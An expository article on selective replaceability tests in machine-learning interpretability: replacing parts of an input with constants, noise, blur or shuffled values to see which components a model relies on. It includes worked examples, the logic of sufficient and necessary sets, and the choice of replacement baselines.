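# Selective replaceability: testing which parts of an input a model relies on by replacing them with noise

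## What the test is and where it comes from

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input is a collection of values, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, the words of a document, or one person's row in a table. The output is usually a score or a list of scores, such as an image classifier's probability for each possible label. A training procedure adjusts the function until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting function can contain millions of numbers, and a person can learn very little by reading them.

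A replacement test finds out which parts of the input matter to a model without looking inside the model. The tester replaces one part of the input with something else, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If the model ignores that part, the output should not change. These parts are called *components*, and the tester chooses their size. A component can be a pixel, a patch of an image, a word, a column of a table, or a whole image if the model takes an image together with a text. A model *relies* on a component to the extent that its output depends on the component's value. Reliance is a property of the model and need not match anything in the world the model is supposed to describe, though mismatches are often the interesting cases.

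In a much-repeated and probably untrue story, a US military branch trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in forests. The network did well on the test photographs but no better than chance when other agencies tried it. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, recreated this problem by training a small classifier on synthetic pictures of trees, tanks and clouds in which clouds appeared only alongside tanks. The classifier scored well on test pictures from the same generator but missed the tanks when the clouds were removed. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because clouds appeared only alongside tanks in the test pictures too.

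Sometimes accuracy is beside the point. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, wanted to know how far COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, depends on race or sex. Such a score could predict well and still rely on something a court considers unacceptable. (They had no access to COMPAS itself, so they studied models that imitate its scores, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors.)

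### From attention to replaceability

The phrase "selective replaceability" comes from Grimm and colleagues, who got the idea from the attention mechanisms in some neural networks. An attention mechanism computes a weight for each component of the input and lets the heavily weighted ones through to the rest of the network. Engineers added these mechanisms mainly to improve performance, but Grimm and colleagues were interested in a side effect, which is that replacing a filtered-out component with reasonable noise would hardly change the final output. This is because the later stages receive little or none of that component's value.

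Anyone can test replaceability in a network, whether or not it has a part labelled "attention", because the test only requires feeding in altered inputs and reading the outputs. A network without such a part may still depend on only a few components of its input. Grimm and colleagues call this pattern latent attention, and they look for it by training a second network, the Latent Attention Network, to propose which components can be replaced with noise.

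In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained two networks together. One chooses which regions of a photograph to cover with random noise that has the same average brightness and spread as the photograph. The other classifies the result. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, the system labelled 68.02% of images correctly with roughly half of the picture covered on average, against 70.22% for an ordinary classifier of the same design on whole images. On CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller images, accuracy fell further, from 75.47% to 67.04%. The covering depended on a part of the training objective that forces the first network to cover something. When Formby and colleagues removed that part, the network left practically the whole image uncovered.

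Even in this system, the design guarantees replaceability only for the classifier, and only once the mask is fixed. The classifier receives no information from a fully covered pixel, but the network that draws the mask takes the entire photograph as input. Changing a covered pixel in the original may therefore change the mask, and with it the answer. One would have to run the test to find out whether replaceability holds for the two networks together.

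Attention in language models filters even less cleanly. Its weights are seldom exactly zero, and beyond the first layer they apply to internal representations that already mix information from several words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews work showing that different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions, which makes the weights a poor guide to what the model uses. Replacing parts of the input with noise is therefore a test worth running even on networks that have attention.

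### Grey squares and shuffled columns

Zeiler and Fergus used this procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), before it was called selective replaceability. They wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern of activity in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who looked only at that activity would have wrongly concluded that the output depended most on the lettering.

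Researchers had also used noise instead of grey before 2017. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 work that covered patches with random pixel values, and Fisher and colleagues list studies going back to 1997 that added noise to the input variables of neural networks.

With tabular data, the usual practice is to shuffle a column. The column keeps all its values, but they end up in the wrong rows and so carry no information about the case in each row. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) applied this to random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote on the answer. One of his datasets recorded how 435 members of Congress had voted on 16 issues, and the forest had to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the column for the fourth issue tripled the error rate. Breiman then trained a forest on that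 column alone, and it misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest trained on all 16 columns.

Grimm and colleagues mostly changed the emphasis. Older tests looked for components whose loss does damage, while Grimm and colleagues asked how much of an input one can replace before the output changes. They also proposed an explanation for why some of the input should be replaceable.

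In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input. They traced the reasoning to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century. In this method, one compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in the result to that respect.

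### The four ingredients

Let F be the model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) an input with d components. The tester divides the components into a kept set K and a replaced set R. The new values come from a *replacement distribution* H, which specifies the possible values and their probabilities. Let η be one draw from H, and let x̃ be the altered input, which agrees with x on K and with η on R. The test compares F(x̃) with F(x).

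Replacement can also be partial. A *mask* m then gives each component a number from 0 (kept) to 1 (fully replaced), and the altered input is

x̃ = m · η + (1 − m) · x,

worked out component by component. A pixel of brightness 0.8 with a noise value of 0.2 and a mask value of 0.25 becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. Grimm and colleagues use this convention. Formby and colleagues count the other way, with 1 for a pixel they keep.

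Every test of this kind has four ingredients: the components, the replacement distribution, a distance between outputs and a decision rule.

The result of the test depends on the size of the components being replaced. Replacing a single pixel of a photograph will rarely change a classifier's output, since the neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, but replacing a patch of a thousand pixels may well change it. These results are compatible because the first replacement tests whether the classifier relies on that one pixel, while the second tests whether it relies on the patch as a whole.

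H can be a distribution with only one possible value, such as the grey square used by Zeiler and Fergus. Breiman's H consists of the values that the same column takes in other rows. Formby and colleagues use Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the photograph.

The distance puts a number on how far the output has moved. It can be the squared difference between two scores, or simply 1 if the top label changes and 0 if it does not. Grimm and colleagues usually take the loss function with which F learned its task, though they allow a different one if the model now serves another purpose. Averaged over draws from H, the distance gives the *distortion*:

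D(R) = E[ d(F(x̃), F(x)) ], with η drawn from H.

Breiman and Fisher et al. instead compare each output with the correct answer and measure how much the model's error increases when a variable is scrambled. Fisher et al. define *model reliance* as the expected loss with the variable scrambled divided by the expected loss without scrambling, so a value of 1 means no reliance and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. An output can change a lot without becoming more or less correct, in which case the distortion is large but the error does not increase.

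The last ingredient is the decision rule, which turns D(R) into a verdict. In the simplest version, R is replaceable if D(R) ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. Much of the literature omits this rule. Zeiler and Fergus print a coloured map, Breiman charts the increases in error, and both leave the verdict to the reader. Covert and colleagues describe each of their 26 methods by three choices: how it removes components, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each component's influence. These choices don't include a decision rule, because an explanation method can stop at the scores.

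*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests models that take two sentences and classify whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The test replaces one sentence with another that is almost always unrelated to the remaining one. The correct label is then nearly always "neutral", so a model that gave the original pair a different label should change its answer. If it doesn't, it has been relying on only one of the two sentences.

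The ingredients of the test are free choices, so a claim such as "the model ignores the background" is incomplete unless it states them. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that when two explanation methods give different results for the same prediction, the difference reflects the methods' underlying choices and not the model, unless the methods share those choices. They advise checking first that both methods use the same output score and divide the input into components of the same size.

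### A small test by hand

For example, the model F(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ does not use the third component of its input. For the input x = (1, 3, 5), the original output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

When R = {3} and K = {1, 2}, the output is still 5 whatever number replaces the 5 in the input, so the distortion is zero for every H.

Now we keep x₁ and x₃ and replace x₂. Let H give the values 0, 1 and 4 with equal probability, and let the distance be the squared difference.

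| Value put in place of x₂ | New output | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 1 |

The distortion is (9 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 14/3, or about 4.7.

Replacing x₁ with the same three values gives outputs of 3, 5 and 11. The squared changes are 4, 0 and 36, so the distortion is 40/3, or about 13.3. The second draw had no effect because it equaled the original value of x₁. A tester who tried only that value would have concluded that F does not depend on x₁, the component with the largest coefficient.

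With a tolerance of 1, only x₃ is replaceable. Raising the tolerance to 5 makes x₂ replaceable too, even though the formula contains it. The arithmetic doesn't determine which tolerance is right.

### Inputs that no data would produce

The toy model is easier to test than a trained one because its formula fully specifies its behaviour and is as valid at x₂ = 4,000 as at x₂ = 3. Training shapes a model's behaviour around the training examples, and far from them the output is whatever the fitted function happens to give.

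In a table of adults that lists each person's age and the number of years since they left school, the two numbers rise together, so plotting one against the other gives a narrow band of points along the diagonal. Shuffling the second column scatters the points over the whole square and creates impossible people, such as a twenty-year-old who left school forty years ago. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) warn of such rows, including retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

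The data manifold is the region that real data occupy, here the diagonal band. An *off-manifold* input, also called out-of-distribution, lies outside this region, where training did not fix the model's behaviour. The model still returns a score, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone that the model is extrapolating.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) works through the diagonal case with a random forest. The true relation depended only on the horizontal variable. The forest reproduced this fairly well where there were data, but in the empty corners its output also varied with the vertical variable. Many of the shuffled points fell in those corners, so the test overstated the vertical variable's importance. The test did detect a real response to that variable in the corners, but the result was misleading about how the forest treats the inputs it would meet in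 use.

Replacing part of an image can just as easily move it off the manifold. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out parts of the scan that have no bearing on the diagnosis flips the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Mill's method requires two cases that differ in only one respect, but the altered scan differs from the original in two, because it has lost the information in the covered regions and now contains black patches. A tester cannot determine from the flip alone which difference caused it. Grimm and colleagues already suspected this kind of problem in 2017 and advised that noise for images and text should lie close to real inputs.

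## What a changed or unchanged output shows

If replacing components of the input changes the output, that proves the model depends on them, but an unchanged output proves much less.

Write the input as x = (x_K, x_R), where x_K contains the kept values and x_R the values to be replaced. The model is independent of R, given x_K, if

F(x_K, r) = F(x_K, r′) for all r and r′.

If this condition holds, no replacement of R can change the output, because the condition covers all values, whatever distribution H they come from and whether or not they look natural. A single replacement that changes the output therefore shows that the condition is false. This assumes only that F always returns the same output for the same input. If it doesn't, the tester first has to rule out ordinary variation between runs.

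Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give an example with the model F(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂, for which F(0, 0) = 0 and F(2, 0) = 1. Only x₁ differs between these inputs, so this one pair proves that F depends on x₁. The proof holds even if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the data, in which case the input (2, 0) never occurs. One changed output doesn't show whether the dependence makes any difference on realistic inputs.

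### Why the converse fails

An unchanged output shows only that F did not respond for this particular x_K and for the values that H happened to supply.

An output may stay unchanged because H never supplies a value that would change it. Grimm and colleagues tested a network that sorts news articles by topic from the number of times each word occurs, and they replaced the counts with zero. A word missing from an article already has a count of zero, so the replacement changes nothing, and the test can never show that the network relies on the word's absence. They give this choice of noise as the reason words typical of other topics did not come out as important.

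Too few draws can miss a dependence. If 5% of the values in H would change the output, twenty independent draws miss all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The kept values can also hide a dependence. For example, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ returns 0 for every x₁ when x₂ is kept at 0.

Trying every possible value of the replaced components would show whether they can change the output for a given x_K, but this is feasible only for small inputs. Ten yes-or-no components have 1,024 possible settings, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

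### Components that conceal each other

Functions of two binary inputs are small enough to check completely. XOR, in the last row of the table, returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. "Flipped" means the tester changes a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. The last two columns give the probability that the output changes when fair coin tosses determine the new values. Both inputs play the same role in each row, so the results for x₁ also hold for x₂.

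| Function and input | Output | Output with x₁ flipped | Output with both flipped | Chance of change, coin for x₁ | Chance of change, coins for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x₁ AND x₂ at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₁ XOR x₂ at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the OR row, changing x₁ has no effect because x₂ already fixes the output at 1. Replacing the inputs one at a time shows that each is replaceable on its own, but they are not replaceable together. Replacing both with fair coin flips gives (0, 0) a quarter of the time, which changes the output to 0.

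*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy of this kind is very common in trained networks, and that interventions on one part at a time systematically miss it. It cites as evidence that engineers can prune a network's parameters without losing much performance. In some cases the redundant part is inactive until a tester disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe such "backup heads" in language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of a disabled part's contribution, so only the remaining 30% was visible as a change.

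Small errors can also add up. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) consider replacing the stages of a network with simplified versions that a person can read. They warn that good results for each stage don't guarantee a good result for the whole network. If twenty substitutes are each wrong on 5% of inputs, their errors could fall on different inputs and together affect every input.

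With XOR, flipping one input changes the output, but flipping both leaves it unchanged, so replacing more of the input hides a dependence that replacing less of it reveals. This happens partly because the replacement is fixed. Setting both inputs to 0 can also leave the output unchanged, whereas replacing both with random bits changes it half the time.

Saturation is a milder form of the OR problem. Many classifiers turn an internal score into a probability with a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. On the standard logistic curve, a replacement that removes 40% of the score, from 10 to 6, lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, about a quarter of a percentage point. Raskutti and colleagues observed saturation in a classifier of handwritten digits. They computed gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The gradients were close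 to zero for images of a zero that the classifier recognised with high confidence. When they followed a path from a blank image to the digit, they found large gradients where the classifier was not yet certain.

Effects can also cancel. The output of F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ stays the same if both inputs rise by the same amount. Cancellation can even happen in the tester's own arithmetic. Suppose that the original output is 5 and that the replacements produce 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The average is still 5, so a tester who averages the outputs before comparing them finds no change. A tester who squares the change on each draw and then averages gets 25. The two procedures are related by

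E[(F(x̃) − F(x))²] = (E[F(x̃)] − F(x))² + Var[F(x̃)].

The left-hand side is the distortion D(R) with squared differences. Comparing averages leaves out the variance. In the earlier hand-worked test, replacing x₂ gave a distortion of 14/3, of which 16/9 came from the shift in the average and 26/9 from the variance.

Some published definitions compare averages, including the definition of a sufficient set in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024). Partial dependence plots, which are popular, also compare averages by showing a model's average output for each value of one input. Raskutti and colleagues point out that for F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, where x₂ is independent of x₁ and has a mean of zero, the plot for x₁ is a flat line.

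### Sufficient sets and necessary components

If a tester replaces the components R with noise and the output doesn't change, this is evidence that the kept components K are enough to produce the output, but not that the output needs K.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines the distinction precisely for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. A set K of components is sufficient for the output F(x) if F(x_K, z) = F(x) for all possible values z of the other components. A component is necessary if every sufficient set contains it. The paper proves that a component is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output.

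If changing component i alone can change the output, then no set without i is sufficient, because i could take the new value while all the others keep theirs. If changing i alone never changes the output, then all the other components together form a sufficient set, so i is not necessary.

Replacing one component at a time therefore tests only necessity. For OR at (1, 1), {x₁} and {x₂} are each sufficient, so neither input is necessary. For AND at (1, 1), both inputs are necessary and only the pair is sufficient.

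A component can matter without being necessary. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) calls a component relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is dropped. By this definition, both inputs of OR are relevant at (1, 1), although neither is necessary. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) treats relevance and necessity as separate problems, with sensitive features as a motivation for studying relevance. Suppose a lender replaces only the applicant's sex, sees no change in the decision and concludes that the model ignores sex. The lender has shown at most that sex was not necessary for that decision. Sex could still belong to a minimal sufficient set for it.

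Strictly sufficient sets are often too large to be very useful. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, therefore study sets that preserve the label with probability above a threshold δ. If the distance is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, this means the distortion must be below 1 − δ. A low threshold can give odd results. For OR at (1, 1), replacing both inputs with fair coin flips still gives the original label three quarters of the time. At δ = 0.7 the empty set qualifies, so the model appears to need neither input.

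A tester can also replace everything and then restore a few components to see whether the original output comes back. Researchers do this inside language models by copying internal values between a run on a clean prompt and a run on a corrupted one. Putting corrupted values into the clean run ("noising") tests which parts are necessary, while putting clean values into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that neither result implies the other. If two parts feed into an OR, noising them one at a time has no effect, but denoising either one restores the output. If they feed into an AND, noising either one changes the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

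Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove that noising can't recover all the parts of an OR and that denoising can't recover all the parts of an AND. Most existing methods for finding the parts behind a behaviour use noising, so they tend to leave out redundant ones. Chen and colleagues compare the results of both. Connections that only denoising finds belong to an OR, those that only noising finds belong to an AND, and those that both find make separate contributions that add up. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined different functions that were all necessary.

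### One input or the whole dataset

A result for one input may not hold for another. In the table above, flipping a single bit changes the output of AND at (1, 1) but not at (0, 0).

Testing single components reveals more when the tester also varies the input. If changing component i alone never changed the output at any input, F would not be a function of i. Every component that a model uses is therefore necessary for at least one input. With OR, for example, flipping either component alone leaves the output unchanged at (1, 1) but changes it at (0, 0).

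However, the dataset may not contain an input that reveals what the model relies on. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, and every dog in the test photographs shows both. Hiding only the face or only the tail will then not change the label in any photograph.

Bassan and colleagues show that a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but only one minimal set is sufficient for all inputs at once. For example, a tester could report either {x₁} or {x₂} for OR at (1, 1), but only {x₁, x₂} is sufficient for every input.

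Averaging over a dataset also hides how a column's influence varies from row to row. Suppose shuffling a column changes 1% of a model's decisions. The column might have a minor influence on many borderline cases, or it might completely determine the outcome for one small group of people. The average is the same in both cases, so only the results for individual rows can distinguish them.

### What "irrelevant" can mean

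People often mean different things when they call a feature irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues define several of these meanings, using y for the real outcome a model is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays.

| Kind of irrelevance | Component x_j is irrelevant if … |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing x_j alone never changes the model's output |
| Marginal statistical | x_j on its own carries no information about y |
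| Conditional statistical | x_j adds no information about y to what the other components provide |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen type predicts y equally well without x_j |
| Causal | intervening on x_j in the world does not change the distribution of y |

A replacement test addresses functional irrelevance, which means that the model's output does not depend on a given part of the input, because the tester runs a fixed model and needs no information about y. A part may be functionally irrelevant for all inputs, in a neighbourhood of one input, or only in the sense that the gradient is zero at a single point. One changed output refutes the claim that the part is irrelevant for all inputs. The digit classifier's zero gradients show that a zero gradient at one point implies little about the other two cases.

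The other kinds can occur without it, and vice versa. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row and that y equals both of them. The models F(x) = x₂ and F(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ then both predict y perfectly. In both cases x₁ is conditionally irrelevant, because x₂ already contains everything it could add. But only the first model ignores x₁, and no amount of data from this source would reveal that difference. A replacement test reveals it, but only by using inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

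An unchanged output also doesn't show that the replaced part of the input has no causal effect on what the model predicts. Suppose heavy rain raises a river, which then floods a town. A model that receives both the rainfall and the river level may ignore the rainfall, because the river level is enough to forecast the flood. Replacing the rainfall with noise would then leave the forecast unchanged, even though the rain caused the flood.

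Raskutti and colleagues compared methods on ten kinds of simulated data, including one in which the outcome depended on the averages of nearly identical pairs of features. Leaving out one feature and training a new model hardly reduced accuracy, because the other feature in the pair was still there, so none of the paired features looked important. Shuffling a feature while keeping the model fixed made both features in each pair look important. Retraining is the right design for finding out whether a feature is worth collecting, and replacement, such as shuffling, is right for finding out whether an existing model uses it.

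The definitions also apply to fairness, with the model's prediction in place of y. Demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of an attribute such as sex, becomes marginal irrelevance. A hiring score that ignores the sex column but rewards height would pass a replacement test on that column and still violate demographic parity.

### Removing the unimportant parts in every combination

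If a model needs only one of two parts of the input, replacing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, but replacing both changes it. If the effects of two parts cancel, replacing either one changes the output, but replacing both does not. To detect both cases, a tester has to replace parts in combination as well as one at a time.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this stricter requirement to a language model's weights, the learned numbers that define its computation. They split the weight matrices of a small model into simple parts that add up to the original matrices. About 10,000 of these parts were in use. A second network estimates each part's importance at each position in a text, and on average about 205 parts per position have an estimated importance above zero.

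One could now remove all the unimportant parts at once and check that the output survives. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to survive every combination of removals, including partial ones. Let g_c be the importance of part c, from 0 to 1. In the convention where a mask of 0 means kept (they count the other way), the part can receive any mask value of the form

m_c = (1 − g_c) · s_c, with s_c between 0 and 1.

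A part with g_c = 1 always has a mask of 0 and stays in place. A part with g_c = 0 can have any mask value. The output must stay approximately the same for every choice of the numbers s_c.

Removing several parts together can hide their importance if their effects cancel. Suppose an output of 3 is the sum of a constant 3 and two parts that contribute +4 and −4. Removing both parts leaves the output at 3, so they seem unimportant. Removing only the first gives −1, and removing only the second gives 7, so both parts count as important under the stricter rule.

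In a more extreme case that Bushnaq and colleagues also describe, someone could invent a separate part for every text in the dataset, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text when all the other parts are absent. This collection would pass the joint test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table and would reveal nothing about how the model works. It would fail the stricter test because leaving some of the other invented parts in place would disturb the output.

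The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and another set does so on a second text, the two sets together should account for both outputs. Without the rule, the combined set might not account for the output on the first text, even though the first set alone does.

For inputs, the corresponding requirement is that D(R′) ≤ ε for every subset R′ of R, not just R itself. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls a kept set with this property "super-sufficient", though it compares averages, whereas D(R) averages distances. Sets that are sufficient in the strict sense of Bassan and colleagues always have this property, because their definition covers every possible value of the replaced components, including the original ones. A test with a single fixed replacement does not guarantee it. For example, the +4 and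 −4 could be two inputs that a tester replaces with zero.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since twenty parts have more than a million subsets even without partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sample combinations at random and also run an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ones. Random removals raised the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. For the search, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore mattered a great deal, and random sampling gave little sign of them.

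But a search without limits can be too strict. Suppose that 10,000 inactive parts each add a disturbance of +0.001 or −0.001 at random. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.1. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves a shift of about 5, even though each part's effect is negligible. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the optimiser use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to one text. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that the output should at least survive the combinations of removals that someone studying or editing the model would realistically try.

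## Choosing what to put in place of the removed parts

A tester who removes part of an input has to put something in its place, because most models can't run on an input with a gap. The ideal replacement would leave no trace of the old value and add no new evidence. None of the usual choices fully does both, and two reasonable choices can give opposite results even for a very simple model.

The function F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 2.3 at x = (0.1, 2). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2, so x₂ seems to matter far more. A tester could instead add a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each component in turn. The number is 0.5 on average. Adding it to x₁ therefore raises the output by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average, while adding it to x₂ raises it by only 0.5, so x₁ now seems to matter more.

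Neither result is a mistake. Zeroing measures a component's weight times its value, so a large value can make up for a small weight. Adding noise measures the weight alone. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use linear models like this one to argue that the problem doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. ("Baseline" is a common name for whatever goes in place of the removed part.)

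The result also depends on whether the noise is added to the old value or replaces it. If the same random number replaces the old value, the average absolute change in the output is 1.23 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ again has a slightly larger effect.

| Replacement | New value of component i | Common use |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | c | grey or black patches, word counts of zero, mask tokens |
| Independent noise | ηᵢ, from a uniform or normal distribution | images |
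| Added noise | xᵢ + ξᵢ | sensitivity to small disturbances |
| Blur | a weighted average of xᵢ and its neighbours | images |
| Shuffling | the value from another position in the same input | images, DNA |
| Real example | the value of component i in another example | tables, images |

### Constants

Replacing the removed parts with a constant requires only one run of the model and no sampling. Grimm and colleagues recommend this where components have a natural default, such as a word count of zero or a black background pixel. Zero works fairly well for word counts because most words are missing from most articles, so the altered input looks like a shorter article.

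Zero can also be an extreme value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a tester sets blood sugar to zero, the input describes a patient with fatally low blood sugar rather than one whose blood sugar is unknown. The column's mean is less extreme but may be just as unrealistic. If half the rows contain 0 and the other half 1, the mean is 0.5, which no row contains.

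Replacing parts of an input with a constant also fails to test components that already have that value. The same article shows this problem with integrated gradients, a method that scores pixels by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero, even when they make up the body of a killer whale. A replacement test that paints parts of the image black has the same problem, and using another colour only moves the problem to pixels of that colour. Running the test with two clearly different colours helps, since no pixel can match both.

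### Random values

Noise has no fixed blind spot, provided the tester averages over enough draws.

For images, the simplest noise gives every pixel an independent random colour. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly always resemble each other, but independent noise destroys this resemblance and produces static with sharp contrasts everywhere, which is rare in photographs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that because of these sharp contrasts, noise and constant colours trigger spurious reactions in a network more easily than blur does.

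Grimm and colleagues recommend keeping the noise close to the data by drawing whole examples at random from the training set, which they call bootstrapped noise. They used it for handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the synthetic tank pictures, but used uniform random colours for ImageNet. The ImageNet masks had richer patterns of contours than the CIFAR-10 masks, which they attributed to the larger images and the greater number of classes. The change in noise could also explain some of the difference.

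In a table, uniform noise is drawn from between a column's lowest and highest values, and a few extreme rows can make that range very wide. If incomes run from zero to ten million, nine out of ten draws will be above one million.

With added noise, the new value stays near the old one, so it is realistic but keeps much of the original information. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a pixel's brightness is either 0.2 or 0.8. The two values are six standard deviations apart, so the altered pixel is still plainly dark or light. A stable output then shows only that the model tolerates small disturbances. Stronger noise erases the old value, but it then amounts to independent noise. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that very strong Gaussian noise approaches uniform noise if the values have to stay within the valid range.

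### Blurring and shuffling

Fong and Vedaldi wanted a replacement that resembles something a camera might do, and settled on blur. In the notation used here, the new value of pixel u is

x̃(u) = Σᵥ g(v − u) · x(v),

where g is a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1. The mask value m(u) controls its width, which runs from zero for a kept pixel to a standard deviation of 10 pixels for a fully replaced one.

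Blurring removes only fine detail. Covert and colleagues note that it fails on large, smooth objects such as mountains, which are still there afterwards. It also fails the strict criterion they propose for removal, that the altered input must not depend on the removed values at all. Because blurring barely changes a pixel that looks like its neighbours, a test that uses it is biased towards finding that edges and textures matter. Heavier blurring removes more, but *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that a very heavily blurred image resembles a single flat colour, so using one is much like replacing the pixels with a constant.

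Shuffling pieces of an image keeps the fine detail but destroys the arrangement, and smoothing does roughly the opposite. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used both to test what convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, rely on. Researchers had concluded from an influential earlier experiment that these networks mainly use texture. Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the squares. A ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. It kept 80% when they smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They concluded that the network relies mostly on local shape. This reliance depends partly on training, since a ResNet50 trained with more modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle.

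These percentages are hard to compare because the distortions differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues themselves found that the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about half of the texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compares distortions at matched strength, estimating how much each one damages the differences between categories. With strengths matched, all five convolutional networks it tested lost more accuracy from Gaussian blur than from distorting the shapes with a warped grid, so they seemed to rely more on texture after all.

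### Pieces of real examples

Grimm and colleagues argue for bootstrapped noise because natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a randomly chosen photograph is certain to be one of them. But the model's input is a collage of pixels from two photographs. Even though each part is realistic, the collage usually has an unrealistic seam where they meet.

A replacement taken from a real example can also contain features the model relies on. When a tester covers a dog's face with the same region of another photograph, that region may contain a cat's face or another dog's. The output then depends on which photograph was used, so the tester needs many replacement photographs to separate the effect of removing the first face from the effect of adding the second.

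For tables, the replacements are usually real values, and *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes two common ways to supply them. One is to shuffle a column, as Breiman did. The other, common in the SHAP family of explanation methods, is to keep some values from the row being tested and fill in the rest from a background dataset.

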